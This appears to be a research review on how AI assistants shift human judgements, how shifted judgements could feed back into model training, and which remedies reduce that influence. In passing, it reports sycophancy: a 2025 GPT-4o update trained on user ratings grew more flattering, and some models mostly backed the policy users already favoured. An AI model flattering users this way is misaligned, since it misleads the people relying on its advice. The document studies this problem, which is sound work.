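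Assistants behave differently again in existing projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 code changes that AI agents had proposed to established public projects. These came from a collection that, by November 2025, held almost a million such proposals from over 116,000 projects. Only 1.3% of the changes added a new library to a project's list of dependencies. The agents used 3,988 different outside libraries in total, far more variety than in the blank-page tests. Agents mostly seem to follow an existing project's defaults, so an assistant's own preferences probably matter most when a project is just starting.

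Developers accepted 57% of the changes that added a library, compared with 73% of all changes. These figures measure how often the AI's choice ended up in the code, not how often developers adopted it as their own default. A developer who approves a change that uses Stripe may have no opinion about payment services, and her project could keep Stripe for years because replacing it takes work.

To find out whether a developer has absorbed an AI assistant's default, researchers would have to see what she picks for a new project when she has no assistant. Twist and Zhang analysed code and did not follow developers.

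### Why users might stay different

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that AI can also show people alternatives they would never have considered. A programmer who knows only Flask may hear about FastAPI from a chatbot, and a job-seeker who looks only at pay may be reminded of pensions. This can happen even as people's choices become more alike. If everyone gets the same five options, each person may consider more options than before while the population as a whole considers fewer.

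Two users of the same model may not get the same answer. They word their questions differently, and a chatbot that remembers past conversations may adapt to each of them. In the advice experiments by Pradhan and colleagues, three of the six models mostly backed whichever policy the user already favoured. A model like that would tend to preserve or widen the differences between users' views. But personalisation might not change the framing. Two women could get tables about different jobs, each suited to her circumstances, with salary in the top row of both.

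People may also have shared a model's lean before they used it. Spiro found that before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters on Metaculus had been too ready to say "yes" on much the same subjects as the models. The comparison covered only five subject areas, too few to rely on, but it would make sense for models to learn common human errors from human writing. A model whose lean matches what most people already think will change few minds. It would mainly affect the minority who think otherwise, whose errors used to offset everyone else's.

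And people shared sources before chatbots existed. Job-seekers who looked for advice online may all have read the same few articles.

### Convergence in decisions

Two people can describe their job offers in the same AI-polished sentences and accept different jobs. To show that their decisions have converged, researchers would have to measure the decisions. One simple measure is the chance that two randomly chosen people pick the same option, which is the sum of the squared shares:

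chance of a match = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

Suppose 70% of people deciding alone take the better-paid of two jobs and 30% take the other. The chance that two people picked at random choose the same job is 0.49 + 0.09 = 58%. If 90% take the better-paid job after consulting an AI, that chance rises to 82%, so their decisions have converged. But if only 30% would have taken the better-paid job alone and the AI raises this to 70%, the chance is 58% both before and after, despite the large shift towards one job.

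A convincing experiment would randomly assign people to decide alone, with one shared model, with a variety of models or each with a different friend. The friend group is needed because any advice changes decisions, and the question is whether advice from one source makes decisions more alike than advice from many. The choices should have several reasonable answers, since people might agree on a single correct answer just because it is correct. Some weeks later, researchers would give everyone a related choice without the AI. They should also record people's reasons, because two people who both rank jobs by salary have the same default even if they choose different jobs.

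Spiro tried to detect the influence of models on real judgements, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The crowd's forecasts moved toward what the models would later predict, but they also moved toward what happened. After allowing for that, Spiro estimates that the crowd moved an extra 0.2 points toward the models for every 10 points between them, with a plausible range from −0.3 to 0.7.

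This was a weak test. Metaculus forecasters were considerably more accurate than the models and had little reason to defer to them. The "after" forecasts were the first recorded from February 2023, when ChatGPT was only a few months old. Spiro also tracked the crowd's median forecast, which can stay the same while individual forecasts become more alike.

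## Can shifted human judgements return to the models through training?

AI developers train new models partly on what people write, ask, rate and label. If earlier models have shifted those people's judgements, new models can learn the shift and pass it on to more people, creating a feedback loop. Glickman and Sharot ran a small loop of this kind in the laboratory, from people to a neural network and back to people, but commercial models learn from far more varied data than one set of answers about faces.

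Suppose the woman with two job offers did get her salary-first habit from a chatbot. She might write on a careers forum that pay is the first thing to compare. She might ask a chatbot which of two jobs pays better, and give a thumbs-up to a table that lists salary first. If she earns extra money by labelling data for an AI company, she might rate a salary-first comparison above another. A developer who collects any of this gets a record made by a human, with no sign that an AI influenced it.

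### Four routes into the training data

The web is the largest source of text for training language models, and AI now writes or edits a good deal of it. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026. They used two AI detectors and corrected for their mistakes, partly by checking how often the detectors flagged pages from before 2022, when hardly anyone used language models to write for the web. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

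AI text was most common on the least connected sites, including those of small businesses and local clubs (27.5% of pages), and least common on the most connected, including those of Wikimedia and the European Union (11.6%). A developer who favours well-connected sites would therefore collect less AI text. But the 24% doesn't measure how much of the web reflects shifted judgements. A page polished by an AI can state what its author has always thought. The woman's forum post could reflect a judgement she took from an AI even if she typed every word herself.

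Shifted judgements can return more directly through chat logs. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) analysed the privacy policies of six American developers and found that all of them train on users' chats by default. Most let users opt out, but some don't. In July 2026 Google said it would also train on photos and other material that people upload through Search unless they opt out, according to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026). A developer can remove the AI's answers from a chat log and keep only the user's questions, but the questions can also contain defaults. Someone who asks which job pays better, for example, is already comparing jobs by pay.

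OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ratings affect models at a later stage of training. OpenAI first fine-tunes a model on ideal responses written by people or by existing models. The model then writes answers to prompts, OpenAI scores them with a mixture of reward signals, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained with an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

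The episode suggests that users' ratings can change a model in public use. It doesn't isolate the effect of those ratings, because the same update also changed how the model handled memory and newer data, and OpenAI thinks the changes acted together. It also doesn't show that AI had shifted the judgements behind the ratings, since people may have liked being agreed with long before any AI encouraged it.

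Developers often collect ratings straight after an answer, when an AI's influence is likely to be freshest. Someone who uses an AI's table to compare jobs, for example, would rate the table before spending a day in the job they choose. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) objects that this treats preferences as fixed. In its two-week trial, immediate evaluations of AI answers differed from later ones, though only eight people took part.

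The remaining route is through people paid by developers or researchers to check an AI's labels. This route has the best experimental evidence.

### Model collapse and the loop through people

Model collapse can occur when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models. Rare things disappear first. For example, if a model uses a certain idiom in one sentence out of 1,000 on average, the chance that 1,000 of its sentences don't contain the idiom is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A new model trained only on sentences without the idiom can't learn it or pass it on. *Context Collapse* (2026) distinguishes this early stage from a late one, in which a model's output has narrowed so much that it no longer reflects the variety of the original data.

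Researchers disagree about how likely severe collapse is. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that even 0.1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving, but also an argument that many of the catastrophic results depend on unrealistic training set-ups. Keeping human data helps. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that training stays stable only if the share of real data is high enough. *Technohybridism* (2026) cites a finding that developers can avoid collapse by adding synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing it.

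In the loop through people, the training data really do come from humans. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of how predictions change the things they predict, calls this an individual feedback loop, in which a decision changes a person's characteristics and developers then use those characteristics to retrain the model. The review contrasts this with cases where a model only affects which data exist. For example, a bank that lends on a model's advice doesn't learn whether the people it turned down would have repaid, but the model hasn't changed those people's minds.

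A test for model collapse could miss shifted human judgements that return to models through training. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as a much larger error than a model would have made after training on the same amount of natural data. If people's own judgements have shifted, a model that reproduces them perfectly has no such error and would pass the test.

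Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue that the usual remedies for model collapse can't fix this. Developers can preserve text from before the AI era, filter out synthetic text and pay people to write something new. These steps keep AI-written material out of the training data, but "they cannot restore the independence of the behaviour that produces it". The woman's post would pass a perfect AI detector. If a developer paid her to write new advice without using AI, she would still put salary first. Text from before 2022 is free of chatbots' influence, but it contains no judgements about anything that has happened since.

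The argument shows that filtering can't solve the whole problem, but not that the problem is large. Human judgements can be more or less independent of AI, and if AI has moved the average opinion on a question by one point out of a hundred, new human data are still nearly as informative as before. The experiments on hidden persuasion and everyday chatbot use found shifts ranging from almost nothing to sizeable, and many of the sizeable ones faded. Developers could also look for people whom AI has influenced less, although people who avoid chatbots probably differ from everyone else in other ways.

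Some loops need no training. *Technohybridism* points out that people can pass an AI's wording on to each other while the model stays the same, although they choose what to keep. A chatbot with a memory might create a smaller loop with a single user. Akbulut and colleagues tested models that drew on a person's earlier conversations without being retrained. If such a model had a record that the woman had asked about pay, it might put pay first again, and she would have one more reason to think that this was her own priority.

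### What happens when people check a model's labels

To train or test a model on a task such as sorting comments by topic, researchers need examples labelled with the right answers. They often pay several people to label each example and use the majority's choice. Since this is slow and expensive, some now have a model suggest labels for people to review.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how AI suggestions affect the labels people choose, with 410 annotators and over 7,000 annotations. In the main experiment, people read 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about vaccines and community support during the COVID-19 pandemic. They chose from 20 labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus", and could apply several or none. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three applied it. One group worked without suggestions.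 Three other groups saw GPT-4's suggestions, either in a plain list, in a list that named AI as the source, or already highlighted on the form.

People working alone applied 40% of the labels that GPT-4 suggested for the same excerpts. When they could see the suggestions, they applied between 81% and 87%, depending on how the form presented them, and the share did not fall below 81% when AI was named as the source. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five people agreed with was 8% when they worked alone and 38% when the form had already highlighted the labels.

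Part of that jump comes from deciding labels by majority vote. If five people each independently have a 45% chance of applying a suggested label, at least three of them will do so about 41% of the time. If the individual chance rises to 70%, the chance of a majority rises to about 84%. This example illustrates how a moderate change in individual judgements can produce a large change in the final data, but it doesn't estimate what the annotators did, because labels differ in difficulty.

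The researchers then calculated how well GPT-4 appeared to perform when they treated the human labels as the correct answers. They used the F1 score, which combines two questions. Precision is the share of the model's labels that are correct. Recall is the share of the correct labels that the model found. F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either one is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

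Suppose a model applies a label to 20 excerpts and people apply it to 10, eight of which the model also labelled. Precision is 8/20, recall is 8/10, and F1 is 0.53. If people instead see the model's suggestions first, they might apply the label to 18 excerpts, 16 of which the model also labelled. Precision is then 16/20, recall is 16/18, and F1 is 0.84. The model's F1 has risen by more than half, although its answers have not changed.

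In the experiment, GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. The score for the label about health education and support rose from 0.20 to 0.76, the largest increase for any label. Llama 3.1, an open model, gained about as much on average when people had reviewed its suggestions. GPT-4's and Llama's labels also matched each other better (0.62) than either matched the labels of people working alone, so a researcher who used one model to check the other would have overestimated how well it agreed with those people.

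The suggestions also changed what the conversations seemed to be about. People working alone found four excerpts in which someone explained a vaccine decision by pointing to data, while people with GPT-4's list found 19. A health department reading the second set of labels might decide to publish more statistics.

GPT-4 may have been right about some of those excerpts. Anyone choosing among 20 labels will overlook a few, and a suggestion can be a useful reminder. The experiment had no expert answer key to separate good reminders from bad influence. Carelessness seems an unlikely explanation, since people with suggestions took no less time, did no worse on questions testing whether they understood the task, and felt more confident in their answers. However, the annotators were ordinary online workers, and subject specialists might have rejected more of the suggestions.

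This is the strongest evidence for one link in the loop, from a model's output to data that look human. Schroeder and colleagues did not go on to train a model on the labels. A developer who did would teach the new model GPT-4's reading of the conversations while believing it was people's reading. Even if nobody trained on the labels, they could affect which version of a model developers choose, because developers use test scores to compare versions. When scored against these labels, a version that read the excerpts as unaided people do would do worse than one that read them as GPT-4 does.

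### The Lock-in Hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the feedback loop between people and AI will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that new evidence can hardly change. The paper supports this with a mathematical model, simulations and an analysis of real conversations.

In the mathematical model, a group of people estimate an unknown number, such as the typical salary for a job. In each round, everyone makes a new measurement that is right on average but contains random error. They report their current beliefs to one AI, which combines them and sends back the result. Each person then combines the AI's answer with her own measurements.

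The trouble is that the AI's answer already includes what she told it earlier, and she treats it as independent evidence. She counts her own evidence twice and becomes more confident than she should be. In the next round she reports this greater confidence to the AI, which passes it on to everyone else. Whether the process runs away depends on this product:

number of people × the AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI

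Trust of 1 means taking the other side's stated confidence at face value, and trust of 0.1 means treating it as a tenth as much evidence. The outcome depends on the product of the number of people and the two sides' trust levels. If the product is 1 or less, new measurements gradually correct the early errors and everyone approaches the truth. If it is more than 1, the recycled evidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so the group becomes certain of an answer that its earliest errors largely determined. With 100 people, this happens when trust on both sides is just over 0.1, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

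Even for a chatbot with millions of users, lock-in depends on how the AI's trust in each person changes as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this trust tends to fall in larger groups. If the AI simply averages its users, giving each of *N* people a weight of 1/*N*, the number of people cancels out. The product is then people's trust in the AI, and lock-in requires them to trust the AI more than their own beliefs. Nobody has measured these quantities for a commercial model. The formal model also leaves out fact-checking and anything an AI learns from sources other than people, which Qiu and colleagues say could pull beliefs away from lock-in.

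AI models can make the same double-counting mistake. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, gave two small language models a series of reports that repeated a single observation, labelled with its source each time. After eight repetitions, models with ordinary training on the task had typically changed their estimate by about one unit of log-odds, enough to turn a 50% probability into 73%, when they should not have changed it at all. Special training removed about 90% of this error. The researchers also simulated a loop in which a more confident AI led people to repeat its claims more often, but they used a formula instead of real people.

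In simulations by Qiu and colleagues, GPT-4.1 Nano played both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The four topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and included whether population decline will be good for future generations. In each round, the authority summarised all 100 opinions, and the simulated people updated their views. On all four topics, opinions converged near one extreme or the other.

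This simulation shows that such a circuit can produce convergence, but it is weak evidence about human beings. One model played every part, the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and they received no new facts. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI-only groups lost variety as they revised stories, while mixed groups of people and AIs balanced creativity and variety better. It also cites preliminary evidence that opinions were less polarised in mixed networks.

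### Did new versions of GPT narrow what people wrote?

For their real-world test, Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users in WildChat. This dataset covers about a year from April 2023 and comes from a free website that gave access to OpenAI's models. A language model listed the concepts in each conversation, and the researchers arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the branch tips and broad groups nearer the root. They counted users' messages as diverse if two concepts picked at random tended to lie on distant branches. The main analysis covered only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

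Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. Because these trends conflicted, the researchers looked for bends in the trend on the dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences on what people write change gradually, so a sudden bend on those dates would suggest that the new version had caused it. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches for which they had data.

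The finding was weaker on other measures. For the last GPT-3.5 update, only two of the six combinations of measure and data showed a statistically significant fall. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users through the updates to see whether the same people's messages became less diverse. All six estimates showed a fall, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one was not (*p* = 0.07).

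The loop would produce a narrowing after an update, but so could a change in who uses the website. A new version may attract people who want help with one kind of task, such as writing a particular type of fiction, and their messages would cluster in one part of the tree even if nobody had changed their mind. The analysis that followed the same users over time best guards against this problem, and it gave the weaker result.

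Changes in the model's features are harder to rule out. If a new version is better at some tasks or refuses others, existing users will adjust what they ask for, and their messages could become narrower from the day of the switch for that reason alone. Tracking individual users doesn't help, because everyone gets the new features at the same time.

The hypothesis also requires each new version to have learned from people whom earlier versions had influenced. Qiu and colleagues assume that new versions were trained on newer human data, but the logs can't show what data OpenAI used or whether that data carried any such influence. Messages to a chatbot are also an indirect measure of belief, since someone who stops asking about religion hasn't necessarily changed her views on it.

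*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) found a different pattern in part of the same WildChat data, covering how 7,955 users phrased their opening requests across about 140,000 conversations. Each user settled into two to four ways of phrasing a request within about five conversations, but users did not become more like each other. They also kept bringing new kinds of task, at a steady rate of roughly two for every three conversations. When 246 of them moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing changed about as much as a new user's does at the start.

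This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, since what people ask for can vary independently of how they word it. Users also chose to move to GPT-4, whereas the website imposed the updates that Qiu and colleagues studied. But this finding does show that people respond to a new model by changing how they use it, so a sudden change in users' messages on the day of an update is weak evidence that the model has changed their beliefs. Qiu and colleagues call their results preliminary and say they are not certain why the drops occurred.

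### Users' own choices in a recommender's data

Shops and streaming services may be more exposed to feedback than chatbots, because they can retrain their recommendation systems on what customers click. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) analyses this with a mathematical model. In each round, some users choose for themselves and others let the AI choose. The system then learns to recommend each item as often as it appears among all the recorded choices.

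One paper measures concentration by the chance that two randomly selected recommendations are the same. It proves that this chance rises with repeated retraining whenever some choices come from the AI, and concludes that long-run diversity depends on the share of choices that are users' own.

The proof doesn't give the size of the rise, but it can be calculated from the proof's assumptions. With ten equally popular films and 1,000 recorded choices in each round, the chance of a match starts at 10%. If users make half of the choices themselves, it eventually settles at about 10.1%. If they make only 1% of the choices, it settles at about 14.3%. If they make none, one film ends up as the only recommendation. In this model, even a modest share of independent choices therefore prevents almost all of the loss, which fits the finding that real data protect against collapse.

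However, the model assumes that users' own choices always reflect their original tastes. Someone who has watched recommended thrillers for a year may choose thrillers even when autoplay is off. Her choice would count as her own in the model, but it would no longer be independent of the AI. The result is also purely theoretical, as Han and colleagues did not test it on a real platform's data.

### A toy model of the loop

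A simple model can show which quantities decide whether a shift grows or fades. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates. Let *x* be the distance between the public's current position on some question and where it would have been without AI. The other quantities are:

- *a*, uptake: the share of the gap between their own position and the model's that people close in each round
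- *d*, correction: the share of the shift that experience, other people and other sources undo in each round
- *g*, amplification: how much a model exaggerates the shift in its training data
- *r*, the share of training data that reflects unshifted judgements

If the average shift in the training data is (1 − *r*)*x*, a newly trained model will sit at *g*(1 − *r*)*x*. People move part of the way toward it, and correction pulls them back:

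next *x* = *x* + *a*[*g*(1 − *r*)*x* − *x*] − *dx*

which simplifies to

next *x* = *x*[1 + *a*(*g*(1 − *r*) − 1) − *d*]

With an uptake of 0.05 and a correction of 0.1, the results are:

| Amplification (*g*) | Unshifted data (*r*) | Change in the shift per round | A shift of 1 point after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | grows 10% | 2.6 points |
| 2 | 0 | shrinks 5% | 0.6 points |
| 5 | 0.5 | shrinks 2.5% | 0.8 points |

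The shift grows only if *g*(1 − *r*) is greater than 1 + *d*/*a*, which is 3 with these numbers. A model can therefore exaggerate people's shift without starting a runaway loop if people take up little of the exaggerated shift and contact with the world corrects them. When the amplification *g* is 5, unshifted data stop the growth once they make up 40% of the total.

An amplification factor of 5 is conceivable, since the face-judging network in the laboratory turned a human lean of 3 percentage points into one of 15. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) also claims that language models typically exaggerate the biases in their training data and that the results flow back into later training, though it does not measure this loop. But amplification depends on how consistent the data are, as it did for the face-judging network.

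The feedback loop between people's judgements and model training should be weaker for facts that people can check than for priorities, framings and tastes. If a chatbot overstates what nurses earn, nurses will discover the error when they are paid, but nothing similar corrects a habit of putting salary first when comparing jobs.

So far the model has had no lean of its own, but developers also make choices that affect a model's answers whatever the public thinks. Suppose these choices add a fixed lean *b*, so that the model sits at *g*(1 − *r*)*x* + *b*. Set amplification at 1, so that nothing is exaggerated, and let *r* = 0 and *b* = 10. With the same uptake and correction as before,

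next *x* = *x* + 0.05 × 10 − 0.1*x* = 0.9*x* + 0.5

The public's position starts at zero, moves by half a point in the first round, and moves by less in each later round. It settles at 5, where the model's pull and the correction are equal. A steady lean that people keep encountering is therefore enough to cause a lasting shift, even without an amplifying loop.

The public can shift without a loop. If developers could train only on unshifted data (*r* = 1), the model would stay at 10 and the public would settle at about 3.3. This would remove a third of the shift and leave the part that came from the developer. The loop matters a great deal without correction. If *d* = 0 and *r* = 0, each new model learns the public's latest position and adds 10 again, so the public moves half a point further in every round and never catches up with the model.

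### Nobody has followed the whole circuit

Researchers have measured several links separately. Experiments have shown that AI can shift people's judgements, and Schroeder and colleagues showed that it can shift the labels people produce. Developers say in their privacy policies that they train on chats, and OpenAI's 2025 update suggests that ratings can change a model within a single release. Evidence is still missing on whether judgements that an AI has shifted make a later commercial model lean further, and whether that model then shifts its own users.

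In June 2026, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno described this closed loop as unstudied. Newer work has measured AI text on the web and simulated people who repeat an AI's claims, but no study yet appears to have followed the whole loop in deployed models. The WildChat analysis comes closest, but it covered only users' messages, not the training presumed to connect one model version to the next.

A developer could test this by randomly assigning some users to a model with a known lean and others to a model without it, then collecting both groups' ratings and unaided judgements. It would train one new model on each group's data, with everything else the same, and give the new models to new participants. If shifted judgements do return through training, the model trained on the first group's data should lean further in the original direction than the other new model, and so should its users.

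Outside researchers could do something similar on a small scale with the labelling task. They could train one open model on labels from people who had worked alone and another on labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions, then have each model make suggestions to new annotators. After three or four rounds, they could see whether the labels were still moving away from those of unaided people or had stabilised.

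## What reduces the influence?

Warning people that an AI can be wrong is the easiest remedy, but experiments have had mixed results. Warnings did not protect people who wrote with a biased autocomplete from its influence. In the tissue-sample task, they seem to have reduced how often people later repeated an AI's errors. A remedy may also address only one part of the problem: the bias in the AI's answers, their influence on the current decision, what carries over to later decisions, or whether people remember where an idea came from.

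Vicente and Matute tested warnings in all three of their 2026 experiments. Participants classified tissue samples first with the AI's labels and then without them. In Experiment 1, some of the 175 students read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. Others read that 80% were correct, which is the same accuracy rate, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy.

Experiments 2 and 3, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, used a more general warning that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased. Experiment 3 added a group that read the warning but never had the AI. These are the error rates for the mixture that the AI got wrong:

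| Experiment | Message | With the AI | Afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | None | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | None | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | None | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

In Experiment 1, students who read no message increasingly followed the wrong labels as the task went on, while those who had read about errors stayed cautious. Vicente and Matute recommend that developers state an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy. That advice goes a little beyond the data, because the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups could easily be due to chance.

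The students who read nothing about accuracy gave the best estimate of how often the AI had been wrong (22%, when the true figure was 17%), yet they followed its errors most. Evidently, people can know roughly how often an AI fails without knowing when to distrust it.

The general warning reduced errors throughout Experiment 2. In Experiment 3, people who had read it followed the wrong labels almost as often as people who hadn't, and it seemed to help only after the labels were gone. The warned group's error rate then fell to 15%, which was not reliably different from the 6% among people who never had the AI. The unwarned group's rate was 24%, clearly higher than 6%. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the inheritance of bias, but the difference between 15% and 24% was not statistically significant, so Experiment 3 alone is weak evidence for this.

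The three experiments are more convincing together. People who had read about errors had later error rates 12, 14 and 9 percentage points lower than people with no message. A rough pooling of the published figures gives a reduction of about 12 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points, so warnings probably halved the later errors in this task. That is a useful reduction in the carry-over, although the later test came within minutes.

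### Why warnings might fail for opinions

Warnings worked better in the tissue experiment than in the autocomplete experiment, but the timing of the tests can't explain the difference. The autocomplete users gave their opinions after they had finished writing, and the warnings in the tissue experiment helped most consistently at the same stage, when people no longer had the AI's help.

A better explanation is that tissue samples have right answers. A person who distrusts a label can look at the sample and see which colour is more common, but nobody can check an opinion on the death penalty that way. The 50/50 samples, which had no right answer, allow a partial test of this idea. In Experiment 1, students who had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong classified these samples in the direction of its bias 45% of the time, compared with 54% for students who had read no warning.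 In Experiment 2, the figures were 59% with the warning and 66% without. Neither difference was statistically significant, which fits the idea that warnings do little when there is nothing to check. But the rate was lower with the warning both times, and the experiments could have missed a benefit of 10 percentage points.

The warnings were also about different faults. People who are warned about errors know to look for false answers, but this doesn't help when a slanted assistant's suggestions are all true.

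Finally, a person reading a sample can ignore the label above it, but someone writing with autocomplete builds their argument partly around its suggestions. A warning can't easily undo that.

The two sets of experiments differed in all these ways at once, so they can't show which difference matters. To find out, researchers could have some people write reports on tissue samples with a slanted autocomplete, and others choose between policies with a slanted label above each pair. If a warning didn't reduce the autocomplete's influence on the tissue reports, the act of writing would be a likely cause. If a warning didn't reduce the labels' influence on the policy choices, a likely cause would be that those choices have no right answer.

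Warnings can also make people too suspicious. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model. Warned students in Experiment 1 did no worse on samples that the AI labelled correctly, but those samples were so easy that people hardly needed its help.

Paying people for accuracy can weaken the influence of an AI's wrong advice, but it may not restore their willingness to admit that they don't know. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to answer about 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. When money depended on their accuracy, people with AI advice still declined only 7% of the time. They also overrode the AI more often, which improved their accuracy.

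### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A person who commits to an answer before seeing the AI's has looked at the evidence at least once and has her own starting point. Mor Naaman, who worked on the autocomplete experiments, writes down his own thoughts before he uses AI, according to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*. This remedy is meant to reduce the AI's influence on the decision at hand.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested whether making a diagnosis before seeing an AI's estimates reduces their influence. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease. Some saw the AI's estimates alongside each X-ray. Others recorded a provisional diagnosis first, then saw the estimates and could revise it.

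Radiologists who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's estimates agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their diagnoses. They took about as long per case as those who saw the estimates from the start. But the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who saw its estimates from the start did slightly better overall, even though they accepted more of its mistakes. The order made little difference for critical or life-threatening findings.

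The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the study included so few radiologists. Earlier research on judging first is mixed. Fogliato and colleagues cite three experiments. Judging first slightly improved accuracy in one, made no detectable difference in another and reduced reliance on wrong advice in the third. They also cite evidence that people find it hard to reverse a decision they have already made, so people who judge first may anchor on their own answer instead of the AI's.

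Giving an AI's answer too little weight is a real problem when the AI knows more than the user. It matters less for questions about the user's own priorities, which the user knows better. The woman with two job offers loses little if she lists what she wants from a job before she asks for a table, and then gives the table's order too little weight. However, if she already has the habit of putting salary first, her own list will probably start with salary.

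Answering before seeing the AI's response also gives people little protection against carrying its bias into their later judgements. In Glickman and Sharot's face-judging experiment, people always answered first and still drifted toward the AI's bias. Practising alone beforehand did not protect people in Vicente and Matute's 2023 tissue experiment either.

Starting a longer task without AI takes time that people may not have. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people a set of documents, some more trustworthy than others, and asked them to write an essay justifying a decision on a civic question. Each participant had either 10 or 30 minutes and could use a chatbot for the first third of that time, the final third, all of it or none of it.

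When people had 30 minutes, those who started without the chatbot wrote better essays and remembered more of the documents than those who had it from the start. When they had only 10 minutes, those who had it from the start wrote better essays. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly varied between the groups, so people may not notice which way of working suits them. The study didn't measure whether anyone adopted the chatbot's views, but remembering more of the documents should make it easier to notice what an AI has left out.

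### Feedback instead of a recommendation

Another approach is for the AI to comment on a person's reasoning without proposing an answer. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two assistants in a simulated investment task. RecommendAI suggested which funds to buy or sell. ExtendAI asked people to write down their plan and reasons, then returned the text with its comments in bold. The researchers had told ExtendAI to point out gaps, such as overlapping investments, and to avoid recommending particular funds. Each of the 21 participants used both assistants, in random order.

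With RecommendAI, the assistant had suggested 45% of the trades people made. With ExtendAI, 23% of trades had not been in the person's own plan. These figures measure different things, so they don't show that ExtendAI had half as much influence. The 45% includes trades people might have made anyway, while the 23% includes changes of mind unrelated to the AI and leaves out trades people dropped because of its comments.

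People's behaviour is better evidence that they stayed involved. With ExtendAI, they opened the details of about 20 of the 31 funds, compared with 13 with RecommendAI. They also took about 17 minutes instead of 9, and spent about half of that time writing out their reasons. But more of them felt confident in their decisions with RecommendAI (86%, compared with 67%), and more said it gave them new insights. They were evenly split on which assistant they preferred. The researchers did not run statistical tests on such a small group, and they had recruited most of the participants through their own networks.

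*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), a paper on the same comparison, points out that feedback can come too late, after people have "settled" on a plan. Settling first protects them from a bad suggestion but also makes good advice less useful, as it did for the radiologists.

An assistant that recommends nothing can still favour some considerations over others, because it chooses which gaps in a plan to mention. It could ask the woman about salary growth in every plan she writes and never about her commute. The "thinking partners" that Rahman and colleagues tested still shifted people's priorities for a short time. Feedback therefore reduces the influence of a ready-made answer, but not necessarily the influence of how the assistant frames the decision.

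There is some evidence that feedback can improve what people later do alone. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), participants who received metacognitive feedback, which was about how they were thinking and working, had about half the odds of letting the AI produce their answers compared with other participants, and they later did better without the AI. Rewarding effort had no significant effect on either outcome. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that people who thought aloud to an assistant later did better alone on similar tasks than people who asked it directly for answers. This is a correlation, and the people who thought aloud may have been more capable or more interested to begin with. Both studies measured skill, so it is an open question whether these habits also help protect people from taking on an AI's defaults.

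### Showing more than one answer

If the woman with two job offers sees two tables, one starting with pay and the other with working hours, she can tell that the order was a choice. The second table also helps her think of reasons that the first alone would have kept her from considering, much as arguing for the other bulb did for participants in the light-bulb experiments.

Researchers have built several versions of this idea. Reicherts and colleagues describe a system that shows radiologists evidence for and against the AI's advice, and another in which a language model plays devil's advocate in a group. They also cite an experiment by Ma and colleagues that compared an AI that gave direct recommendations with one that set out the evidence for and against each possible answer and one that argued against whichever answer the user preferred. Each design had advantages and drawbacks, and direct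 recommendations were not always the most effective.

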